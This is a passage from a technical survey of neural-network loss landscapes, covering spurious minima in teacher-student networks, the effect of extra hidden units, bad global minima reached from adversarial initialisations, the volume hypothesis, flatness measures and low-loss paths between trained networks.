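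Two variations support the compensation explanation. In a few runs with a sigmoid-shaped activation function, no units pointed against the teacher. Such a function is odd, so it has no component that gives the same output for opposite weight vectors. The researchers also made compensation impossible by forcing the student's weight vectors to keep their length and stay at right angles to each other. The discrete loss levels vanished, but training with 17 units still never recovered the teacher, so removing one kind of trap is not enough to make training succeed.

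### Adding hidden units

The main experiment used a teacher with 17 units and students with 17, 18 or 19, each trained from 10,000 random starts.

| Student units pointing against the teacher | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (teacher recovered) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
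| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |
| Other outcomes | 3.85% | 18.79% | 0.01% |

Other tables in the same paper give success rates of 57.5% and 64.2% for 18 units and 77.5% for 19, so the exact figures are less certain than the sharp rise. Safran and Shamir had seen the same effect. They found far fewer traps with one extra unit, and none with two in students of up to 20 units.

Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, proved that adding one unit can turn a local minimum into a saddle point. Splitting a student unit into two that point in the same direction and add up to the original leaves the output unchanged, so the slope of the loss is still zero. Moving the two weight vectors apart by equal and opposite amounts then slightly raises their combined output for inputs near the boundary where the original unit switched on, and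 leaves it the same elsewhere. If the student's output was too low near that boundary, this lowers the loss, so the point is no longer a minimum.

They proved that every trap of a student no wider than the teacher contains at least one unit that can be split with this result, if the lengths of the student's weight vectors add up to no more than those of the teacher's. They could not prove that all traps meet this condition, but every trap they found by gradient descent, with six to 100 units, did.

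When the student and teacher have equal width, each global minimum is an isolated point, and the loss is convex near it. A wider student can split a teacher unit among several of its own units in any proportion, so its global minima form connected sets, and the loss is not convex even close to them. Local convexity near the teacher therefore does not explain why over-parameterisation helps.

The splitting theorem covers copies of old traps, but a wider network can also have new ones. Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, used symmetry to follow several families of traps in large networks as they added units. When all student units point against the teacher in the same way, adding one unit turns the traps into saddle points. When one unit differs from the rest, some traps remain after one unit is added, and it takes two to turn them into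 saddle points. The extra units create downhill directions at these points but hardly change the loss there.

These results seem to conflict with the zero in the second row of the table, since Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli found no stable trap with $k_1=1$ for a student with one extra unit. But Safran and Shamir had verified a trap for eight teacher units and nine student units in which two student units point against the same teacher vector. Arjevani and Field calculate that such traps are close to becoming unstable, which would shrink the region from which descent reaches them. The traps probably still exist at 17 teacher units but are almost never reached from random starts.

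Some runs do end in traps where two or more units point the wrong way. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli found that the extra unit contributes to these traps, so splitting a unit in a narrower network's trap does not produce them. In the table, 0.36% of the runs with two extra units still end in such traps.

For some teachers, no number of extra units removes every trap. Zimmermann and colleagues constructed a teacher with two inputs and three units of equal length, at angles of 0, 150 and 240 degrees. They proved that every student with three or more units has a trap, and checked the proof with the computer proof checker Lean. In the wider students, the extra units share the direction of one unit in the three-unit trap. Pushing them apart raises the loss, because the student's output is already too high near that unit's boundary. The result is consistent with the splitting theorem, which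 assumes that the teacher vectors are all at right angles to one another, as three vectors in a plane cannot be. The proof does not establish how often gradient descent reaches the trap.

Changing the architecture does remove it. Zimmermann and colleagues added a trainable linear term $b\cdot x$ to the student's output, known as a skip connection because it bypasses the hidden layer. If the teacher vectors lie in one plane, the teacher's output weights are positive, and the student is at least as wide as the teacher, then no traps with non-negative output weights remain. The linear term corrects the linear part, so the hidden units have only the $|z|$ parts to fit. They conjecture that the same holds for teacher vectors in any number of dimensions. Whether skip connections help deep networks in the same way is unknown.

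### Finite data and quadratic units

With a finite training set, the loss can have spurious solutions as well as traps. Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová (2020), in *Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions*, studied units that square their weighted sums. Apart from a constant factor, the output is then

$$f_w(x)=x^{\mathsf T}A\,x,\qquad A=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_kw_k^{\mathsf T}.$$

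The squared error is a convex function of the matrix $A$. If the student has more hidden units than inputs, it can produce every matrix of this form and move freely among them, so the loss has no traps. The student can then fail to recover the teacher's matrix only if another matrix also fits all the examples. The minima that the paper calls spurious are therefore spurious solutions in the sense used here.

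Sarao Mannelli and colleagues calculated how the probability of having no such solutions depends on the number of examples, the input dimension and the teacher's width. Making the student wider still doesn't change this probability, because the set of possible matrices stays the same. They also showed that gradient descent recovers the teacher under the same conditions.

Counting parameters and equations gives rough limits on the number of examples needed. A teacher with $M$ units has a matrix with $NM-M(M-1)/2$ free parameters, and fewer examples than that cannot determine it. For random inputs, $N(N+1)/2$ examples are always enough, because each example gives a linear equation for the entries of $A$. With 1,000-dimensional inputs and three teacher units, the limits are 2,997 and 500,500 examples. The student has more than a million weights, so it can have more weights than examples and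 still have no spurious solutions.

Annesi and colleagues asked how the student's width affects the start of training when both networks are much narrower than the input. They also used quadratic units, averaged over each hidden layer. Much as in the phase retrieval loss, they divided the squared error on each example by $a+y$, where $y$ is the label and $a$ is a constant. Again, the Hessian at a random starting point has a direction correlated with the teacher once there are enough examples. For a very wide student, the required number of examples per input dimension is

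$$\alpha=\frac{M(1+a)}{2}.$$

With one teacher unit and $a=1$, this gives a threshold of 1, compared with 1.13 for a student with a single unit. As $a$ approaches zero, the threshold falls to $M/2$, the value below which no method can extract any information about the teacher.

At intermediate widths, the threshold has no simple formula. It generally falls as the student gets wider, but it rises slightly near the width above which the eigenvector's overlap with the teacher jumps to a positive value at the threshold instead of growing gradually from zero. In these wider students, the useful direction already appears at lower loads when the system is finite, because the noise eigenvalues that should hide it are extremely rare. The gap between the smallest noise eigenvalue and its theoretical limit shrinks only as $1/\ln N$. Annesi and colleagues also estimated the load at which the direction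 loses all information about the teacher, and this load fell with width in every case they examined.

This calculation covers only the curvature at the start. In phase retrieval, the traps themselves become unstable only at a much higher load. No one yet knows how that load depends on the student's width, so there is no formula for the width at which gradient descent recovers the teacher.

### Learning before overfitting

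When the labels contain noise, a student with more weights than examples can fit the noise. In the wide two-layer networks of Montanari and Urbani, described in the previous section, this overfitting begins only after a time proportional to the number of hidden units. Greater width therefore makes it easier to stop training after the network has learned the hidden direction but before it overfits.

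Extra width delays overfitting but does not prevent it. Training passes through the good fit while the loss is still positive, so a calculation that describes only the zero-loss solutions would miss it.

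## Deep networks that fit their training data and predict badly

With unlimited training data, a network cannot fit the data and still predict badly, but real data sets are finite. On a finite data set, the binary-weight student with random features had exponentially many good solutions and far more spurious ones, which fit the data but predict badly. Ordinary training of deep networks hardly ever finds a spurious solution, so researchers have had to look for them in other ways.

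In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and four colleagues gave random labels to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and found that several popular image classifiers could still reach zero training error. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, 2019) reports that this took about as long as training on the correct labels. No network can predict unseen random labels better than chance, but the result implies that spurious solutions, which fit the training data and predict badly, also exist for correct labels. A network that can memorise 50,000 arbitrary labels can also fit 25,000 correct labels together with 25,000 wrong ones. If only the correctly labelled half counts as training data, the network fits all of it and misclassifies the other half.

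### Reaching a bad solution with SGD

Liu and colleagues asked whether SGD can end at a spurious solution when all the training labels are correct. They changed only the starting point.

1. Make several copies of every training image, and set a random selection of the pixels in each copy to zero.
2. Give each copy a random label.
3. Train a network on these copies with plain SGD until it fits them all.

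They called the resulting weights an adversarial initialisation. Preparing it requires the training images but not their correct labels. They then trained the network on the original images with the correct labels.

They tested four architectures (VGG16, ResNet18, ResNet50 and DenseNet40) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CINIC-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, with five runs of each combination. Plain SGD fitted the correct labels in nearly every case, about as fast as from random weights, but test accuracy was up to 40 percentage points lower. The drop was largest on CIFAR-100 and comparatively small for DenseNet40.

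The test accuracies below are for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Data augmentation means training on randomly cropped and mirrored images, and momentum means that each weight update includes a fraction of the previous update.

| Added to plain SGD | Random start | Adversarial start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
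| Weight decay and data augmentation | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

The first row describes two kinds of network with zero training error, one with a test error of 15% and the other with 44%. A standard deep network therefore has both good and spurious solutions. The spurious solution is still right 56% of the time, much better than the 10% expected from guessing. Making more randomly labelled copies of each image lowered the accuracy further.

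Plain SGD moved the weights by only about a fifth of their length from the adversarial start, compared with nearly their whole length from a random start. The bad solutions also had larger weights, and small, deliberately chosen changes to the images more easily caused them to misclassify, which suggests small margins.

Liu and colleagues argue that regularisation helps because it penalises complicated networks whether or not they fit the data. The penalty changes the landscape far from any minimum and pushes SGD away from the bad start. As evidence, they report that with all three additions the weights moved a distance 12.4 times the length of the final weight vector. But the starting vector must have been at least 11 times as long as the final one, so most of the movement may be the weights shrinking.

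Momentum is also hard to fit into this explanation, because it repaired almost all the damage by itself while leaving the loss unchanged. At the setting used, momentum on a steady slope eventually makes steps ten times as large as they would be without it, and the researchers acknowledge that very large learning rates might also free SGD from a bad start. The experiments show that common training methods escape bad starts, but the reason is less certain.

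### Drawing solutions at random

Training from a specially prepared initialization shows that spurious solutions exist, but not how common they are. The most direct way to estimate how common they are is to draw weights at random and keep only the networks with zero training error, a procedure called guess and check. If most of these networks predict well, good predictions do not depend on gradient descent.

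In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that networks that fit the training data and predict well occupy much more of weight space than those that fit it and predict badly. On very small training sets, guess and check and other gradient-free methods reached test accuracies comparable to those of SGD. The sets had to be small because a random rule labels 16 two-class examples correctly with probability 1 in 65,536, and 32 with probability 1 in about 4 billion.

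Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced part of this agreement to SGD's starting weights. They produced 2,000 small convolutional networks with each method, using 16 MNIST images of zeros and sevens. When they drew the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, SGD averaged 83.6% on the test images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. Weights this large produce large outputs, so the loss is almost zero as soon as the answers are right, and SGD practically stops. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check did not improve, because rescaling a layer of these ReLU networks does not change their answers.

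A typical random solution thus had a test error of about 17%, compared with 4% for SGD and 50% for guessing. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from random solutions, it improved almost all of them. Widening the networks improved the solutions SGD found, but it didn't change the accuracy of random solutions or the share of weight space that fitted the data. Adding layers made random solutions worse, while SGD's solutions got worse or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, but they expect depth to be useful when there is more data.

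*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) tested larger training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The convolutional networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 binary weights. With ten classes, a random rule labels all 600 images correctly with probability $10^{-600}$, so guessing is impractical. The paper instead used the Wang-Landau algorithm from statistical physics, which estimates the number $g(A,Q)$ of weight settings that give $A$ correct training answers and $Q$ correct test answers.

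The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and accepts the change with probability

$$\min\Big(1,\frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\Big),$$

where $A'$ and $Q'$ are the new numbers of correct answers. Every visit to a pair $(A,Q)$ raises the current estimate of $g$ there, which makes further visits less likely. This drives the walk towards rare combinations. Once it visits all pairs about equally often, the estimates are close to the true proportions.

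The number of solutions peaked sharply at one test accuracy, so a random solution would almost certainly have an accuracy close to that value. Gradient training's advantage over this typical accuracy generally shrank as the training set grew. Pakman and colleagues think this resolves a conflict between Peleg and Hein's results and those of Yang and colleagues, who ran simulations on larger data sets and found that the most common solutions often predicted as well as SGD solutions.

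Two features of the method limit the result. The count included only solutions within a band of test accuracies ten percentage points wide, which was chosen after trial runs. A walk that flips three to nine weights at a time could also miss isolated solutions, which are the majority in binary perceptrons.

### Why a typical solution can be good

A short calculation shows how more data can make spurious solutions rare. Suppose that a random network computes exactly the same function as the teacher with probability $p$. A network with a test error of at least $\epsilon$ fits $P$ independent examples with probability at most

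$$(1-\epsilon)^P\le e^{-\epsilon P}.$$

On average, networks that fit the data despite such an error therefore occupy at most a fraction $e^{-\epsilon P}$ of weight space, while perfect solutions always occupy at least a fraction $p$. Once $P$ is well above $\ln(1/p)/\epsilon$, a random solution is very unlikely to have such an error.

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) made this argument precise and estimated $p$ for networks whose weights can take $Q$ values, including zero. A wide student can copy a narrow teacher by matching a few of its hidden units to the teacher's and setting the output weights of the others to zero. The incoming weights of the unused units can then take any value, so a great many settings of the student's weights copy the teacher.

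For example, suppose there are 100 inputs, the teacher has five hidden units, the student has 1,000, and each weight has 16 possible values. The student has 101,000 weights, but only 1,500 of them need particular values: 500 incoming weights and all 1,000 output weights. So $\ln(1/p)$ is at most $1500\ln16\approx4160$, and about 42,000 examples are enough for a typical solution to have a test error below 10%. The student can therefore predict well with more than twice as many weights as examples, even if the training method doesn't favor solutions that predict well.

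In the random-feature model, by contrast, typical solutions had a test error of about 29% regardless of how many weights the student had. The student's weights are $+1$ or $-1$, so it cannot give a feature zero weight. Its random features also prevent it from matching the teacher exactly, so $p$ is zero and the argument does not apply. It was also trained on only three examples per input dimension.

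Spurious solutions also disappear from a solvable model with a different architecture and more data. Above a load of about 1.25, the binary perceptron with a teacher has no solution except the teacher. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025) prove a similar result for a broader class of models in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*. Given a teacher, the test error of a random solution becomes exactly zero above a certain number of examples.

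The theorems and the physicists' calculations are therefore consistent. Peleg and Hein's random solutions, trained on 16 images, predict better than guessing but clearly worse than the solutions a good algorithm finds, as do those of the random-feature model. The results of Pakman and colleagues suggest that this difference narrows with more data.

Width and depth can also have opposite effects on guess and check. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied a network that has to recover a hidden low-rank matrix from a limited number of linear measurements. The network's estimate is a product of weight matrices, possibly with a nonlinear function between them. They proved that, with no activation function or with one such as tanh, guess and check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than weights drawn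 without looking at the data. When the network is linear and its weights are suitably scaled, guess and check gets better with depth and eventually becomes perfect.

Both effects follow from how random matrices multiply. In a product of very wide matrices, the entries are almost independent, so measuring some of them gives almost no information about the others. A product of many matrices is close to a rank-one matrix, which helps if the hidden matrix is too. In the paper's experiments, gradient descent from small starting weights predicted well at every width and depth tested. The paper describes its theorem on width as the first proof that guess and check can be worse than gradient descent.

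For ReLU networks with continuous weights, exact copies of a teacher usually have no volume in weight space, because some weights would need exact values. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) therefore counts networks that stay close to the teacher when all the weights vary slightly. If a network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can produce the labels, a random network of width $W$ and depth $D$ that fits the training data needs a number of examples roughly proportional to $wdWD$ to predict well. This second network has about $W^2D$ weights, so it can need far fewer than one example per weight.

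Madhow and Wang also bound the test error when a fraction $c$ of the labels is wrong. This bound is of order $Wc$, so for a width of 1,000 it is informative only if fewer than about one label in 1,000 is wrong. Like the other positive results for typical solutions, theirs requires that a comparatively small network can produce the correct labels, at least approximately. Nobody knows how small such a network could be for photographs or text.

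### Does training prefer wide regions?

In the binary models, the successful algorithms found rare solutions with high local entropy, meaning that many other solutions lie nearby. The counterpart in a deep network is a flat region, where the loss stays low when the weights change. Three training methods are designed to find such regions.

Entropy-SGD, introduced by Pratik Chaudhari and colleagues in 2017, replaces the loss $L(w)$ with

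$$-\ln\int e^{-L(w')-\frac{\gamma}{2}|w-w'|^2}\,dw' .$$

This quantity is low when many weight vectors $w'$ near $w$ have a low loss, and $\gamma$ sets how near they must be. At each step, a short noisy walk around the current weights estimates the slope. Replicated SGD trains several copies of the network and pulls them towards their common centre. The copies can get close together while keeping different weights and a low loss only where the low-loss region is wide. Sharpness-aware minimisation considers the worst nearby point instead and minimises

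$$\max_{|\delta|\le\rho}L(w+\delta).$$

In practice, it takes a small step uphill, measures the slope there, and uses that slope to update the original weights.

In its first tests, Entropy-SGD reached about the same test error as ordinary SGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Fabrizio Pittorino and colleagues reported in 2021 that both Entropy-SGD and replicated SGD consistently improved the predictions of common image classifiers. In the same year, Pierre Foret and colleagues found improvements with sharpness-aware minimisation. The dense-cluster idea predicts these improvements, but each method also changes the path of training, so the improvements need not come from flatness.

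Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, show that even the flattest solutions can predict badly. In their example, the inputs are lists of $+1$ and $-1$, and the label is the product of two entries. In a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms (constants added to the weighted sums), all the flattest solutions predict well. When the first layer has bias terms, there is a solution that is as flat as any other but fails on every input outside the training set. In some settings, methods that minimise sharpness still find solutions that predict well even though equally flat, bad ones exist, so something besides flatness must affect which solutions they find.

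Flatness is also hard to define, because rescaling a ReLU network can change it without changing any output. Take a network with one hidden unit, $w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$, and a single training example with $x=1$ and label 1. If the loss is half the squared error, every solution has $w_1w_2=1$ and $w_1>0$, and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is $w_1^2+w_2^2$. This eigenvalue is 2 for $w_1=w_2=1$ and about 100 for $w_1=10$ and $w_2=0.1$, although the two networks have the same output for every input.

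Researchers have responded with measures of sharpness that do not change under such rescaling. In 2023, Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues applied such measures to modern networks, including transformers, and found that they correlated poorly with test error. In some cases, sharper networks predicted better on data from a different source.

Newer measurements suggest why studies of flatness disagree. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) estimated the volume of the low-loss region around trained networks. They moved away from the trained weights in 500 random directions, which they scaled to the size of the weights in each part of the network to reduce the rescaling problem. In each direction, they recorded the distance $r$ at which the training loss passed a threshold. For a network with $n$ weights, the volume is proportional to the average of $r^n$.

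The first experiment supports the link between volume and good predictions. Adding wrongly labelled images to the training set produced networks that still fitted the original images but predicted worse. On the original data, these networks occupied much smaller volumes. The difference was noticeable even when wrong labels made up about 3% of the data.

Their second experiment suggests the opposite. They trained networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of MNIST and compared them using the loss on the 1% alone. All of them fitted this small set. The networks trained on more data predicted far better but occupied much smaller volumes than the network trained only on the small set. Fan and colleagues conclude that a small data set has excellent solutions that training misses because they are too sharp. With more data, the flat solutions lose volume faster than the excellent ones, which become relatively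 large.

Among networks trained on the same data with different batch sizes, however, those with larger volumes predicted better. So flatness can go with better or worse predictions, depending on what differs between the networks.

The volume estimates are crude. In a network with 100,000 weights, a 1% larger radius gives a volume $10^{432}$ times as large, so the largest of the 500 distances practically determines the result. The method also measures one region at a time, without counting similar regions. On two small artificial tasks, the networks that training found had smaller volumes than those trained on more data. Volume can explain this only if the networks with smaller volumes are more numerous.

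### Low-loss paths between trained networks

If we train a deep network twice from different random weights and average the two sets of trained weights, the resulting network usually performs badly. The loss rises along the straight line between the two solutions, partly because the order of the hidden units is arbitrary.

Two ReLU units with incoming weights 1 and −1 and output weights of 1 compute $|x|$, and they still do if the incoming weights are swapped. Halfway between these two networks, both incoming weights are zero, so the output is zero for every input. A layer of 128 units has about $10^{215}$ possible orderings, so two training runs will almost never produce the same one. Reordering the units of one network to match those of the other lowers the loss barrier between them considerably.

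Curved paths can avoid the barrier without reordering. One method joins two solutions with several straight segments and trains the corner points until the loss is low along the whole path. The MNIST networks of Ersoy and colleagues, described in the section on jamming, also moved towards one another at almost constant error.

*Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network* (Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues, 2025) examines a network trained on random labels. Each of its 50 hidden ReLUs receives a separate part of the 1,000 inputs, and the output weights are fixed, so the hidden units are not interchangeable. Gradient descent stopped finding solutions at a load of about 1.8, far below the capacity of 2.65. Just below a load of 1.8, solutions from different runs had an overlap of about 0.6, and straight lines between them crossed barriers, so differences in the order of the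 units cannot be the only cause of barriers.

Zambon and colleagues used hybrid Monte Carlo to explore the solutions more widely. This method gives the weights random velocities and lets them move over the landscape like a particle. At low temperature, the weights stayed close to where they started. They then simulated two solutions at once with a ratchet, a penalty that applied only when the two moved further apart than their smallest distance so far. The pairs met without making any training errors on the way.

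The paths were winding and led through a narrower region with slightly lower loss. The researchers also pulled groups of five solutions together, much as replicated SGD does. Each group ended at a point deeper in this region, and the end points of different groups overlapped by about 0.9. Zambon and colleagues picture the solution set as a compact centre with spikes, where gradient descent ends on the spikes. Near its limit, then, gradient descent in this network does not reach the most central solutions, although a simple version of the dense-cluster idea would suggest that it does.

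At a load of 0.2, the simulations no longer got stuck, and at low temperature there was no barrier on the straight line between two samples. Preliminary tests with real data gave similar results. *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches* (2026) introduces a method for sampling the solutions of larger networks.

A connected set of solutions can contain some that predict well and others that predict badly. Fan and colleagues point to grokking, where the test loss changes greatly while the training loss stays low. In such cases, a path without barriers leads from solutions that predict badly to ones that predict well.

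### Training in a single pass

Many language models are trained on most of their text only about once. Kamali and Urbani point out that single-pass training has no separate training error. Each example is new when the model first uses it, so its loss at that point is an estimate of the test loss. Single-pass training therefore rules out spurious solutions, as unlimited data did in the previous section.

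Such a model also cannot reach zero loss. The same words can continue in different ways, so some constraints contradict each other, and even the best predictions leave a positive cross-entropy. The picture in which good and spurious solutions coexist at zero training error therefore does not describe this kind of training. Training can still get trapped or slow down, as it does in the two-layer networks that learn from a teacher with unlimited data.

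*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) also measures volume, but replaces zero training error with similarity to a trained network. It estimates the probability of randomly drawing weights that are near the trained network's and give almost the same outputs. This definition also works for Pythia 31M, a small language model. It measures how precisely the weights must be set to reproduce one model's behaviour, but does not compare the volumes of good and bad models.

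Researchers have also found that randomly changing the weights of a pretrained language model can improve its performance on particular tasks, and that this happens more often with larger models. The improved weight settings resemble a dense region of solutions, except that they are identified by a task score instead of a set of constraints.

Zambon and colleagues note that the link between language models' good predictions and their relatively high training loss is poorly understood. Their simulations at higher temperatures give a first idea of what a landscape can look like at higher training loss. With training errors of up to about 30%, simulations of the network near its limit no longer got stuck, and samples from different starting points were statistically alike and far from the central region. The network was small and its labels were random, so the result may not carry over to language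 models.

Zero training error becomes possible again when a pretrained model is trained further on a small data set for many passes. Spurious solutions can then exist, but training starts from weights that already predict well, the opposite of the adversarial start that Liu and colleagues used.
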